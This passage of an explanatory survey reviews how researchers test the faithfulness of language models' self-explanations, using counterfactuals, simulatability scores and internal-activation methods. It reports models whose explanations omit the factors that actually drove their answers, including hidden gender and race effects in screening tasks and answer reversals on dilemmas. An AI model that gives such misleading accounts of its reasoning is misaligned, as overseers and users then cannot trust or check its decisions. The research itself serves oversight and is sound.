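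On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower: 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. One question concerned a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. All of these explanations came from chain-of-thought prompts, so the models wrote them before answering. The method can also test explanations written after the answer, but the scores may differ.

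### Asking what would flip the answer

Some explanations can be tested without a search for influential changes because they already include one. A doctor could ask the model what would have to change about the heart patient for the model to answer "no heart disease". If the model replies that a normal ST segment would be enough, the doctor can make that change in the input and run the model again. Researchers call such a reply a self-generated counterfactual.

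Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, illustrate this with a model that rejects a résumé for a senior software job. When asked for a small edit that would change its answer, the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. They then submit the edited résumé in a new conversation, because in the old one the model could accept it merely to stay consistent with the request. If the model accepts the résumé in the new conversation, they count the explanation as faithful.

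They also had models list the words they needed for an answer, or black those words out. If the explanation is faithful, the model should be unable to answer once those words are gone. The results varied so much that the researchers advise against trusting self-explanations in general. On film reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blacking out for Falcon 40B, but Llama 2's counterfactuals did not work on the other three datasets.

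A model can pass this check by changing far more of the input than necessary. For example, rewriting a negative film review entirely as praise will flip the answer without revealing which words made the original negative. A useful counterfactual must be both valid, meaning it flips the answer, and minimal, meaning no smaller change would flip it.

Minimality is hard to measure in ordinary text because nobody can try every possible edit. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this by using tasks with only two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible inputs each. The heart-disease task, for example, used age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The team ran seven models on every input, so they knew which changes would flip each answer.

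They measured the distance between two patients by expressing each difference as a fraction of the feature's range and averaging over the four features. Suppose the nearest patient with the opposite answer differs only in age, by a tenth of its range. That patient is at a distance of 0.1/4 = 0.025. If the model instead proposes changing the sex and moving the other three features by half their range, the distance is 2.5/4 = 0.625. The excess distance is 0.625 - 0.025 = 0.6. The proposal may well flip the answer, but the doctor would not learn that a small change in age was enough.

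When the researchers simply asked for counterfactuals, most were valid but far from minimal. OpenAI's o3 changed its answer every time, but its counterfactuals on heart disease had an average excess distance of 0.50, half the span of the dataset. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it proposed the largest house allowed. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the counterfactuals were minimal.

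When asked for the smallest input change that would alter their prediction, the models often proposed changes that were too small. On an income-prediction task, the share of valid counterfactuals, those that did alter the prediction, fell from 97% without this request to 36% with it. The valid ones were close to minimal, but most proposals would have led a user to believe that an insufficient change was enough. No model found the exact minimal change more than 32% of the time on any task.

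Neither poor arithmetic nor unstable answers explain the failures. In a separate test, o3 always picked the nearest of four candidates. With Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, 91% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, the researchers found no attempt to predict its own answer to the altered input, and it often referred to the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

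Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about scale in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and e-SNLI, and the share of valid counterfactuals rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edits also stayed close to the original texts, but the study could not measure whether they were minimal. Film reviews are also a weak test of self-knowledge, since anyone can guess that replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" will change the predicted sentiment.

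Prompts that make a counterfactual look better can make it less faithful. When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models name their key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and matched human judgments of the evidence better, but they flipped the answer less often. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) finds that models compressed by storing their numbers at lower precision generally produce less valid and less fluent counterfactuals. The effects of compression are hard to predict, so the paper recommends checking faithfulness separately for each use.

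### Odd inputs, combined causes and empty mentions

Random insertions often produce sentences that nobody would write, and how a model behaves on them may reveal little about how it behaves on normal text. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues had a language model filter the insertions and kept the most natural 20%. Many of these still read badly, so in 2025 they kept only 5%. They add that people also need to know a model's reasons on confusing inputs, perhaps especially on those. Rewriting whole concepts gives smoother text, but not always sensible cases. For their 2026 study of heart-disease and other profiles, Mayne and colleagues tried Matton and colleagues' method on profiles of breast-cancer patients. Some of the results were medically inconsistent, so they took their altered inputs from real data instead.

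A single change can also miss causes that work together, like the words "mediocre" and "bad" in the film review from the first section. Neither appears influential on its own, so the test penalizes an accurate explanation twice for citing both. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts at once, but the number of tests grows quickly. The heart patient's nine features form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three.

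An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by making the model give more weight to another part of the input. In one of Siegel and colleagues' examples, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the model has to decide whether the man is outdoors. Changing "building" to "greyish building" changed a large Qwen model's answer from "neutral" (99.8%) to "entailment" (93.8%). The model explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and the researchers classed this as unfaithful. But if the new word somehow made the model give more weight to the sweeping, the explanation is partly right. Atanasova and colleagues consider such cases rare, and argue that an explanation should mention the insertion anyway because the answer changed when it appeared. This is reasonable if the user wants to know what changed the answer, but less so if they want to know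 how the model reasoned.

An explanation can also mention a word without giving it credit for the prediction. Under word matching, "the patient's anxious mood is irrelevant" counts as a mention of "anxious", while "he seems nervous" does not. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 explanations by hand and found no paraphrases, but their models imitated short human explanations, and chatbots may vary their wording more. A language model can judge whether an explanation gives real credit, as in Matton and colleagues' method, but it also makes mistakes. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. Siegel and colleagues tried a judge but kept word matching because early results suggested the judge would introduce new errors.

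### When models stop following the cues

Cue tests depend on the model making a mistake. If a model ignores the professor's suggestion, its explanation has no influence to mention or omit. Mayne and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures disappear as models improve, and call this the vanishing signal problem. Suppose a weak model follows the cue on 400 questions out of 1,000 and a strong one on 10. The strong model's score is then based on ten unusual questions and doesn't measure the faithfulness of its explanations for the other 990 answers. Mayne and colleagues quote the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic stated that it had no viable dedicated tests of reasoning faithfulness.

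In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a newer model, Qwen3-8B, acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where a hint had changed its answer to a difficult science question. The models Zaman and Srivastava tested did so in at most 20% of cases. The studies used different questions and judges, so the two figures don't measure a trend, but they show that the early results don't apply to all current models. Even a model with a high score may have learned to acknowledge familiar kinds of hints while still omitting other influences.

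Models can also reason unfaithfully when no cue has been planted in the prompt. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found this frequently on ordinary prompts. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for influences that models leave out of their reasoning when they assess job applicants, loan requests and university applications. In hiring, it found an unmentioned preference for female candidates in five of seven models, and unmentioned effects of Black-sounding names in five. The shifts were small, around 3 to 5%, and would be easy to miss in a single case, but a model that screened applicants on a large scale would apply them to tens of thousands of decisions.

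## Testing faithfulness by predicting the model's other answers

The tests in the previous section check whether an explanation names a change that altered the answer. Researchers can also check whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to similar inputs, as Mayne and colleagues say a faithful explanation should. Suppose the model answered "heart disease" because of a patient's flat ST segment, and its explanation cites that segment. A reader would then expect a different answer for a similar patient with a healthy ST segment, and running the model would confirm it. If the patient's age had decided the answer instead, the prediction would fail.

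The observer can be a person or another language model. This test doesn't require researchers to plant a cue or judge whether a sentence counts as mentioning it, and it can credit an explanation for describing how several features work together. But an observer can also predict correctly for reasons unrelated to the explanation's faithfulness, and the methods below differ mainly in how they deal with this.

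### Explanations that give away the answer

In the simplest version of the test, the observer reads the input and the explanation, then predicts the answer being explained. The heart patient's explanation ends with "this makes heart disease likely". Anyone could name the model's answer from those words alone, even if neither the ST segment nor the chest pain had affected that answer, a problem researchers call label leakage.

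Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. Leakage inflates the observer's score, though they don't consider leakage itself a fault, since a good explanation often makes its conclusion obvious.

Their observer was a small language model, T5, which they trained to predict the other model's answers. It made three predictions for each case: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone was enough for a correct prediction, they classed it as leaking. They then calculated the benefit of the explanations separately for the two groups and averaged the results:

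LAS₁ = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone, for leaking explanations

LAS₀ = the same difference for non-leaking explanations

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 100%. The other ten lower it from 60% to 50%. The average gain over all 100 cases is 26 points, but the leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points.

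Hase and colleagues rebuilt the post-hoc design from the e-SNLI paper with a newer model, and the adjustment made a large difference to its results. On e-SNLI, the observer predicted 99.97% of the model's answers when given the input and the explanation, but the LAS was only 4.3 points, with a margin of error of 4.1. On the common-sense questions of CoS-E, the observer's accuracy was 92.3% and the LAS was −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Human explanations of the correct answers to the same questions had an LAS of 14.7.

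LAS can be unstable when nearly all explanations leak, because the few that don't still determine half of the score. LAS also depends on the choice of observer. When three of the researchers replaced T5 as the observer on 600 cases, their judgments of leakage agreed fairly well with T5's (a correlation of 0.53), but their scores for individual explanations agreed less (0.29).

Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations. The ratings did not rise with LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

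### Predicting the answers to new questions

An explanation that restates the answer helps an observer much less if they have to predict the answer to a different question. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation lets people predict a model's answers to other questions. In one example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is not common. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, and a reader would expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no".

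To test this systematically, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation of a yes/no answer. Human annotators judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each follow-up, using common sense only where the explanation left a gap. The researchers discarded the follow-ups for which the explanation implied no answer, about four in ten, and put the rest to the model that had given the explanation. Precision is the share of these remaining follow-ups on which the model gave the implied answer.

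Post-hoc explanations had a precision of 76.8% for GPT-3.5 and 83.9% for GPT-4. The second task was to choose which of two replies to an online post people had preferred. Precision on that task was 85.2% for GPT-3.5 and 91.5% for GPT-4, this time with GPT-4 as the observer. Chains of thought scored within three points of these figures. The measure can detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected.

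Chen and colleagues considered precision of around 80% low for questions with only two possible answers. They did not measure how well observers would have done without the explanations, so it is hard to tell how low that figure is. Many follow-up questions are easy to guess, and an observer who knows what most models would answer could score well without reading the explanations.

An observer can make a wrong prediction even when the explanation is faithful. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, the model compares a hummingbird's weight with a pea's, and the follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer who understands that the model compares weights may still predict the wrong answer, because the answer depends on the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

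Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, and found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision (0.012). Noise in the ratings can't fully explain this, because different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make its behaviour any easier to predict.

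### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues added the missing comparison. Their observer makes two predictions about each new input. For both, it sees the original input, the model's answer to it and the new input, but only for the second does it see the explanation. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A_with and A_without are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy is 70% without it and 79% with it, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The observer made 30 errors in 100 predictions, and the explanations removed nine of them. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives an NSG of 30%, because three of the ten remaining errors disappear. An NSG of 0 means that the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means that they made the predictions worse.

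The researchers ran this test on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using 7,000 pairs of inputs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain profiles of people, from which the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee would resign, or whether a bank customer would sign up for a savings product. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about self-driving cars.

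For the six profile datasets, the new input was another entry in the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. In one published pair, the model had judged the heart patient healthy and included his normal cholesterol and blood pressure among its reasons. The second patient was identical except for borderline high cholesterol and high blood pressure. An observer who relied on the explanation would see that two of the stated reasons no longer applied. The employee dataset is synthetic and a program generated the dilemmas, so not all of the inputs describe real cases.

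Five language models served as observers. They read the explanation as the work of a doctor, an analyst or another human expert, and had to predict what that expert would decide about the new case. These are some of the results, averaged over the five observers:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
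| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Across all 18 models, the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best models' explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models scored higher, but the strongest commercial models did no better than a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, which had the highest NSG of all. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made no clear difference.

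Newer releases have superseded all 18 models, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The figures also combine results for explanations written before the answer and explanations written after it.

Explanations helped observers more when the models reported high confidence. They raised the observers' accuracy by 11.9 points on average, compared with 4.5 points when the models reported low confidence. Yet the high-confidence answers were no more likely to be correct.

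### Weak and misleading explanations

The NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on the diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models made the observers' predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's NSG was −30.4%, meaning that the observers made nearly a third more errors after reading its explanations. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, Qwen 3 32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%, so the weakness may extend to other ethically sensitive questions.

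In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes could continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving, and that a car should not deliberately hit pedestrians when it has an alternative. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation for its first choice and made the same reversal. Both models' choices killed the men each time, although their explanations for the first choice gave no weight to gender.

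Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation gave her occupation as the main reason and did not mention race or marital status. Yet it predicted that an otherwise identical executive who was Black and divorced did not earn more than $50,000.

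In the income data as a whole, however, changes to education and occupation were more likely than others to produce a highly misleading explanation, while changes to race, sex or age were not. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts, and were not systematically hiding social bias.

The word "misleading" overstates the explanations' role in these cases, because the count includes inputs on which all five observers would have been wrong without the explanation too. Some of the errors are also due to chance in the models' answers, since each model answered each input only once.

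To find out how much randomness in the models' answers affects the scores, the researchers ran two models many times on every new input. They then calculated the NSG of an imaginary observer who always predicts a model's most common answer to each input. This observer would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 35.6% and 34.9% for the real explanations. Randomness therefore keeps the highest achievable score for Qwen well below 100%, but it explains less than half of the gap between the real score and 100% for either model.

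NSG also can't give an explanation credit for correctly saying that a choice was arbitrary. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 explained that it had chosen "arbitrarily" because the format required a choice. This explanation may be accurate, but a single answer to the second dilemma can't confirm it. Mayne and colleagues suggest sampling the model's answer repeatedly and comparing the distribution of answers with the observer's predictions.

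### How the observer affects the score

The gain depends on which observer reads the explanation. The three weaker observers improved by 11 to 12 points, but GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved by only about 5, partly because they were already right more often. The difference remains after normalizing, since their accuracies imply an NSG of about 24%, compared with 33 to 36% for the weaker three. The five observers ranked the 18 models in much the same order, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single percentage.

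Some of the improvement came from correcting the observers' tendency to expect a new answer too often. When the model's answer had stayed the same, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39% of cases, and explanations reduced this to 12 to 20%. An explanation could have this effect by describing the model's criteria, or merely by making the original answer sound firm. Only the first is evidence of faithfulness, and explanations from other models produced most of the same gain.

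People may benefit much less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

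The volunteers also wrote how they had reached their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up, such as that only some pupils qualify for free school lunches, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail led volunteers to abandon a correct guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer used this to predict the model's answer about police officers.

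Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models as observers, using explanations from GPT-4 and two other models. Post-hoc explanations raised the weaker observer's accuracy by 31.5 points and the stronger observer's by 15.6. The observers could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. On questions the volunteers also answered, a language model's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for a human reader.

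The results also depended on how the follow-up question was written. Volunteers gained six points when it added background facts to the original question, but nothing on average when it was a new question written by a language model. Each type had only 100 predictions, so these differences are tentative, but they suggest that an explanation's score depends partly on which follow-ups the researcher chooses.

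A later study by the same researchers, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared post-hoc explanations with feature attributions put into words. The observer, GPT-5 mini, had to predict a model's answers to other questions about the same passage, and the score counted exact matches. These were the gains for the three models, in percentage points:

| What the observer read | Gain |
|---|---|
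| The highest-scoring sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The highest-scoring words, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| High-scoring evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's own post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |

A stiff template that pointed to a whole sentence was thus several times as useful to the observer as the model's own fluent explanation. Rewording the evidence made it read better but removed most of the benefit. However, the researchers picked the follow-up questions at random from those about each passage. An accurate reason for one answer may have no bearing on another, so the small gains from post-hoc explanations don't necessarily mean that the explanations were unfaithful.

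### Observers that solve the task themselves

A language model can often predict another model's answer by working out its own answer. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this shortcut in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using text classifiers that sorted biographies by profession, news by topic, and reviews and other short texts by sentiment or emotion. Observers read examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its output for new texts.

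Even when the observers saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes, they predicted more than 70% of the outputs correctly on several datasets. The researchers had chosen the new texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means an observer that always gave the correct class would score 50%. To score above 70%, the observers had to match more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes, so they were evidently inclined to make many of the same mistakes.

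Explanations added only small gains for three of the four observers, and the pattern reversed for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The quality of the explanations seemed to matter little. For one set of biographies, one method described the class "dentist" with terms such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", and the observer scored 71.2% with either. Explanations made a clearer difference on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

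An earlier study had tried to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", but Poché and colleagues show that this creates a new one. They added a deliberately empty explanation that only names the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0", and it beat every genuine method. It let the observer match the labels to the professions and go back to solving the task on its own, without learning anything about how the classifier worked. This is a form of the label leakage that Hase and colleagues had tried to control for.

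The objection about hidden names does not apply to Mayne and colleagues' study. Their observers saw the ordinary answer options and the model's original answer in both conditions, so an explanation had no secret labels to reveal. It might still indicate the answer for the new patient, for instance by stating that high blood pressure would have changed the verdict, but a faithful explanation should do that.

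Because of the task-solving shortcut, the observers' 82% accuracy with explanations partly reflects their own judgment about the patients. But they could use the same judgment without explanations, and NSG subtracts that baseline. An observer that ignored the explanations and solved each case itself would have a gain of about zero, so the shortcut alone can't produce a positive NSG. It may also lead observers to miss information in the explanations that a more attentive observer would have used.

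Subtracting a no-explanation baseline doesn't fully isolate faithfulness, because an observer can learn about the task as well as the model from an explanation. For example, an observer who learns from the explanation that a flat ST segment can be a sign of poor blood supply may judge the next patient better. The model may reach the same conclusion for other reasons. The observer's prediction of the model's answer then improves even though the explanation did not reveal how the model decided.

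The two studies also differ in ways that limit the comparison. Poché and colleagues' observers had at most 15 billion parameters, did not reason before answering, and received no explanations of texts similar to the one they had to classify. Mayne and colleagues used larger observers and gave them an explanation of a case very similar to the new one. Their tasks were also harder, and the 18 models averaged only 39 to 67% accuracy on the six datasets with known answers. Knowing the correct answers would therefore not have been enough to predict what the models would say, although a tendency to judge cases the same way would have helped.

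Subtracting the baseline has its own drawback, because anything that makes a model easier to predict leaves less for the explanation to add. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method for training a model to follow the rules it states. After one version of this training, observers predicted the model's behaviour with 78.5% accuracy without the stated rule, up from 73.0%, which lowered the NSG. A low NSG can therefore mean either that a model's explanations are poor or that its behaviour needs little explaining.

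In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues tested models' explanations of their unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. They used two Qwen models and five observers, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Without special training, the models' explanations did not help the observers predict what would happen when the prompt changed. If observers' own knowledge were the main limit on the gains from explanations, the explanations should have helped most in cases like these, where a model did something surprising. The result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because their study covered choices between two options, mostly about short, structured profiles. Users are more likely to ask for an explanation when a model has done something odd, and there is so far less evidence that explanations help in those cases.

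## Comparing the explanation with the model's computation

The tests in the last two sections use only a model's inputs and outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency, meaning how well a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. They accept Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, which concerns the model's reasoning. Changing an input and comparing outputs doesn't reveal that reasoning, because different internal processes can produce the same outputs. For example, a network might use some of its weights to choose "heart disease" and others to write the reasons. Training could make the answer and the reasons agree without either depending on the other, so their agreement doesn't establish that the explanation reflects how the network made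 its decision.

A passed test is also provisional, because researchers may not have tried the change that would expose an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank compare such tests to police questioning a suspect for hours, and a test of the model's internals to a lie detector. Like a lie detector's readings, the results of an internal test need interpretation.

They grant that a model could contradict itself while using the same parameters throughout, but they still consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness. This requirement seems too strong, because in Camburu and colleagues' example of the dog and the husky, two contradictory explanations are both faithful.

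Parcalabescu and Frank also ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely between tests. On ComVE, 86% of the explanations from one Llama 2 chat model passed the inserted-word test for faithfulness, while 19% passed the test that builds new inputs from explanations. For a Falcon model, the figures were 22% and 95%. So the tests can't all measure the same property, although one of them could still measure faithfulness.

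Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the models worded their explanations differently in each run and the results of most tests changed noticeably. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) treats this variation as a separate objection. The assumption that identical answers come from identical reasoning is hard to apply to a model whose answers to the same prompt vary between runs.

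Mayne and colleagues base their argument on what users need. They compare a self-explanation to LIME's simple model, which predicts the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs without copying its computation. A doctor who wants to know how the heart model will treat the next patient can use such an explanation even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the network. This is a good reason to run prediction tests, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If the doctor wants to know whether age decided this patient's result, successful predictions about other patients are only indirect evidence about that one computation.

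### Failing together and using the same words

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) looked for signs that a model's answer and explanation come from connected processes. They trained T5 on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E to write an answer followed by an explanation.

In their first test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent each input word. If the answers got much worse but the explanations did not, or the reverse, the two could not be strongly connected. They measured an explanation's quality by how much it helped another model find the correct answer.

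On the first version of CoS-E, answer accuracy fell most steeply as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. One question was what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. Up to a variance of 15, the model answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason. At 20, it no longer gave a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

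The test assumes that outputs that fail together share a mechanism. But both outputs depend on the same noisy words, so enough noise could ruin two separate mechanisms at about the same point. Parcalabescu and Frank also object that the criteria for counting failures as similar were loose.

The second test checks whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same words. For each word, Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated how strongly a tiny change in the numbers representing it would affect the answer's score. When they masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of words with the strongest effect and retrained the model on the masked texts, its explanations were worse than when they masked random words. Masking the words that mattered most to the explanation also reduced answer accuracy more than random masking did. Both results held on all three datasets.

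Doing more damage than random masking is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a decision about the heart patient and a textbook remark about him would both depend on "chest pain" more than on "the". Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the two properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the two sets of important words directly. The researchers turn each word's Shapley value for the answer, φⱼ, into a share of the total:

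rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

They calculate the same shares for every token of the explanation and average them. The score is the cosine similarity between the answer's shares, aⱼ, and the explanation's average shares, eⱼ:

CC-SHAP = Σⱼ aⱼeⱼ / (√Σⱼ aⱼ² · √Σⱼ eⱼ²)

Suppose the heart patient's profile had only three words and the explanation only two tokens, with these invented shares:

| Word in the profile | Answer | First token of explanation | Second token of explanation | Explanation average |
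|---|---|---|---|---|
| "forties" | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "pain" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "flat" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

CC-SHAP = (0.6 · 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.6) / (√0.46 · √0.46) = 0.21 / 0.46 ≈ 0.46

The answer depended mostly on the patient's age and the explanation mostly on the ST segment. The score would have been 1 if the two columns of shares had been identical. Scores can fall as low as −1, because a word can make the answer more likely and the explanation less likely.

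For post-hoc explanations, the average scores of the 11 models on the five tasks were between −0.27 and 0.26, so the answer and the explanation mostly had quite different patterns. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the versions without chat training on every task. Model size had no clear effect. The method took about four minutes per example.

CC-SHAP assumes that a faithful explanation draws on the input words in roughly the same proportions as the answer. This is doubtful, because a full sentence may depend on input words that a one-word answer does not. The score also doesn't reflect what the explanation means. "His age decided it" and "His age played no part" could both depend heavily on the word "forties" and get the same score. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP, like the earlier tests, measures self-consistency, but they consider it closer to the model's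 internal workings.

### Copying activations between runs

An answer and an explanation can depend on the same word but process it differently. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, therefore compare the activations behind the two outputs, using a technique called activation patching. Applied to the heart patient, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the real profile and save its activations, its answer and its post-hoc explanation.
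2. Replace "flat ST segment" with "normal ST segment", chosen so that the answer changes, and measure how probable the original answer is now.
3. Repeat the altered run, but copy in one saved activation. The rise in the original answer's probability is the effect of that activation.
4. Do this for each layer and each position from the replaced word onward, then repeat the whole procedure for the probability of the original explanation.

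If the replacement lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.2 and a copied activation raises it to 0.6, that activation's effect is 0.4. The procedure produces one grid of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. The score, which Yeo and colleagues call Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity between the two grids.

They tested six Gemma 2 models on 100 examples from each of CoS-E, e-SNLI and ComVE. Causal Faithfulness scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.51, and models trained to follow instructions always scored higher than models of the same size without that training. CC-SHAP sometimes gave a very different result. For example, on ComVE, the smallest model without instruction training scored 0.82 on CC-SHAP and −0.06 on Causal Faithfulness.

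Yeo and colleagues consider patching more reliable because Shapley methods remove words at random, which creates inputs unlike anything the model has seen. In one check, they replaced the words that made a ComVE statement illogical. Patching gave the replaced words more importance than the rest of the sentence in nearly 95% of cases, while SHAP did so in only 12%. However, patching measures how well an activation undoes the same replacement, so it was almost bound to favour those words.

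The method requires replacement words that change the answer and have the same number of tokens as the original words. If age alone decided the heart patient's answer, changing the ST segment would not change the answer, so there would be no effect to trace. The score also assumes that activations with similar effects on the answer and the explanation play the same role in both. An activation that carries the word "flat" could support the decision in the answer but a textbook remark in the explanation.

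Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that internal similarity can be a poor guide to what drives an answer. They compared a model's direct answer with its answer after a chain of thought, using a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into separate features. Removing the features active in both runs lowered the answer's probability far more than removing random ones, but the degree of overlap barely predicted the size of this effect. When overlap was above the median, the effect was above its own median 54% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

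### Erasing the concepts that an explanation names

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to extract the concepts that a post-hoc explanation names, then look for those concepts in the activations that produced the explained model's answer.

The researchers first tried this on questions that require two steps. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. If the explanation named Bergman, they used another method to translate the model's earlier activations into words and checked whether his name appeared. For Gemma 2 27B, this method found the named intermediate step in 68.8% of cases with correct answers and 60.2% of those with wrong ones. For a Mistral model, the figures were 51.1% and 32.6%.

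This version can't distinguish a concept the model used from one that was merely present. It can also miss a concept because the translation is imperfect. Across the four models, it found the correct intermediate step behind only 48% to 65% of correct answers. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes took a shortcut, such as linking *Persona* directly with Sweden.

The second version removes the concept and measures what happens to the answer. For news articles and legal documents, the researchers calculate a direction for each concept by subtracting the average activation of texts without it from the average of texts with it. While the model chooses a category, they subtract a growing fraction of this direction from its activations:

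h → h − λc, with λ rising from 0 to 1

Here h is the activation and c is the concept's direction. The slope of the answer's probability against λ measures the concept's importance, and slopes that could easily be due to chance count as zero. An explanation's score is the share of its named concepts that count as important.

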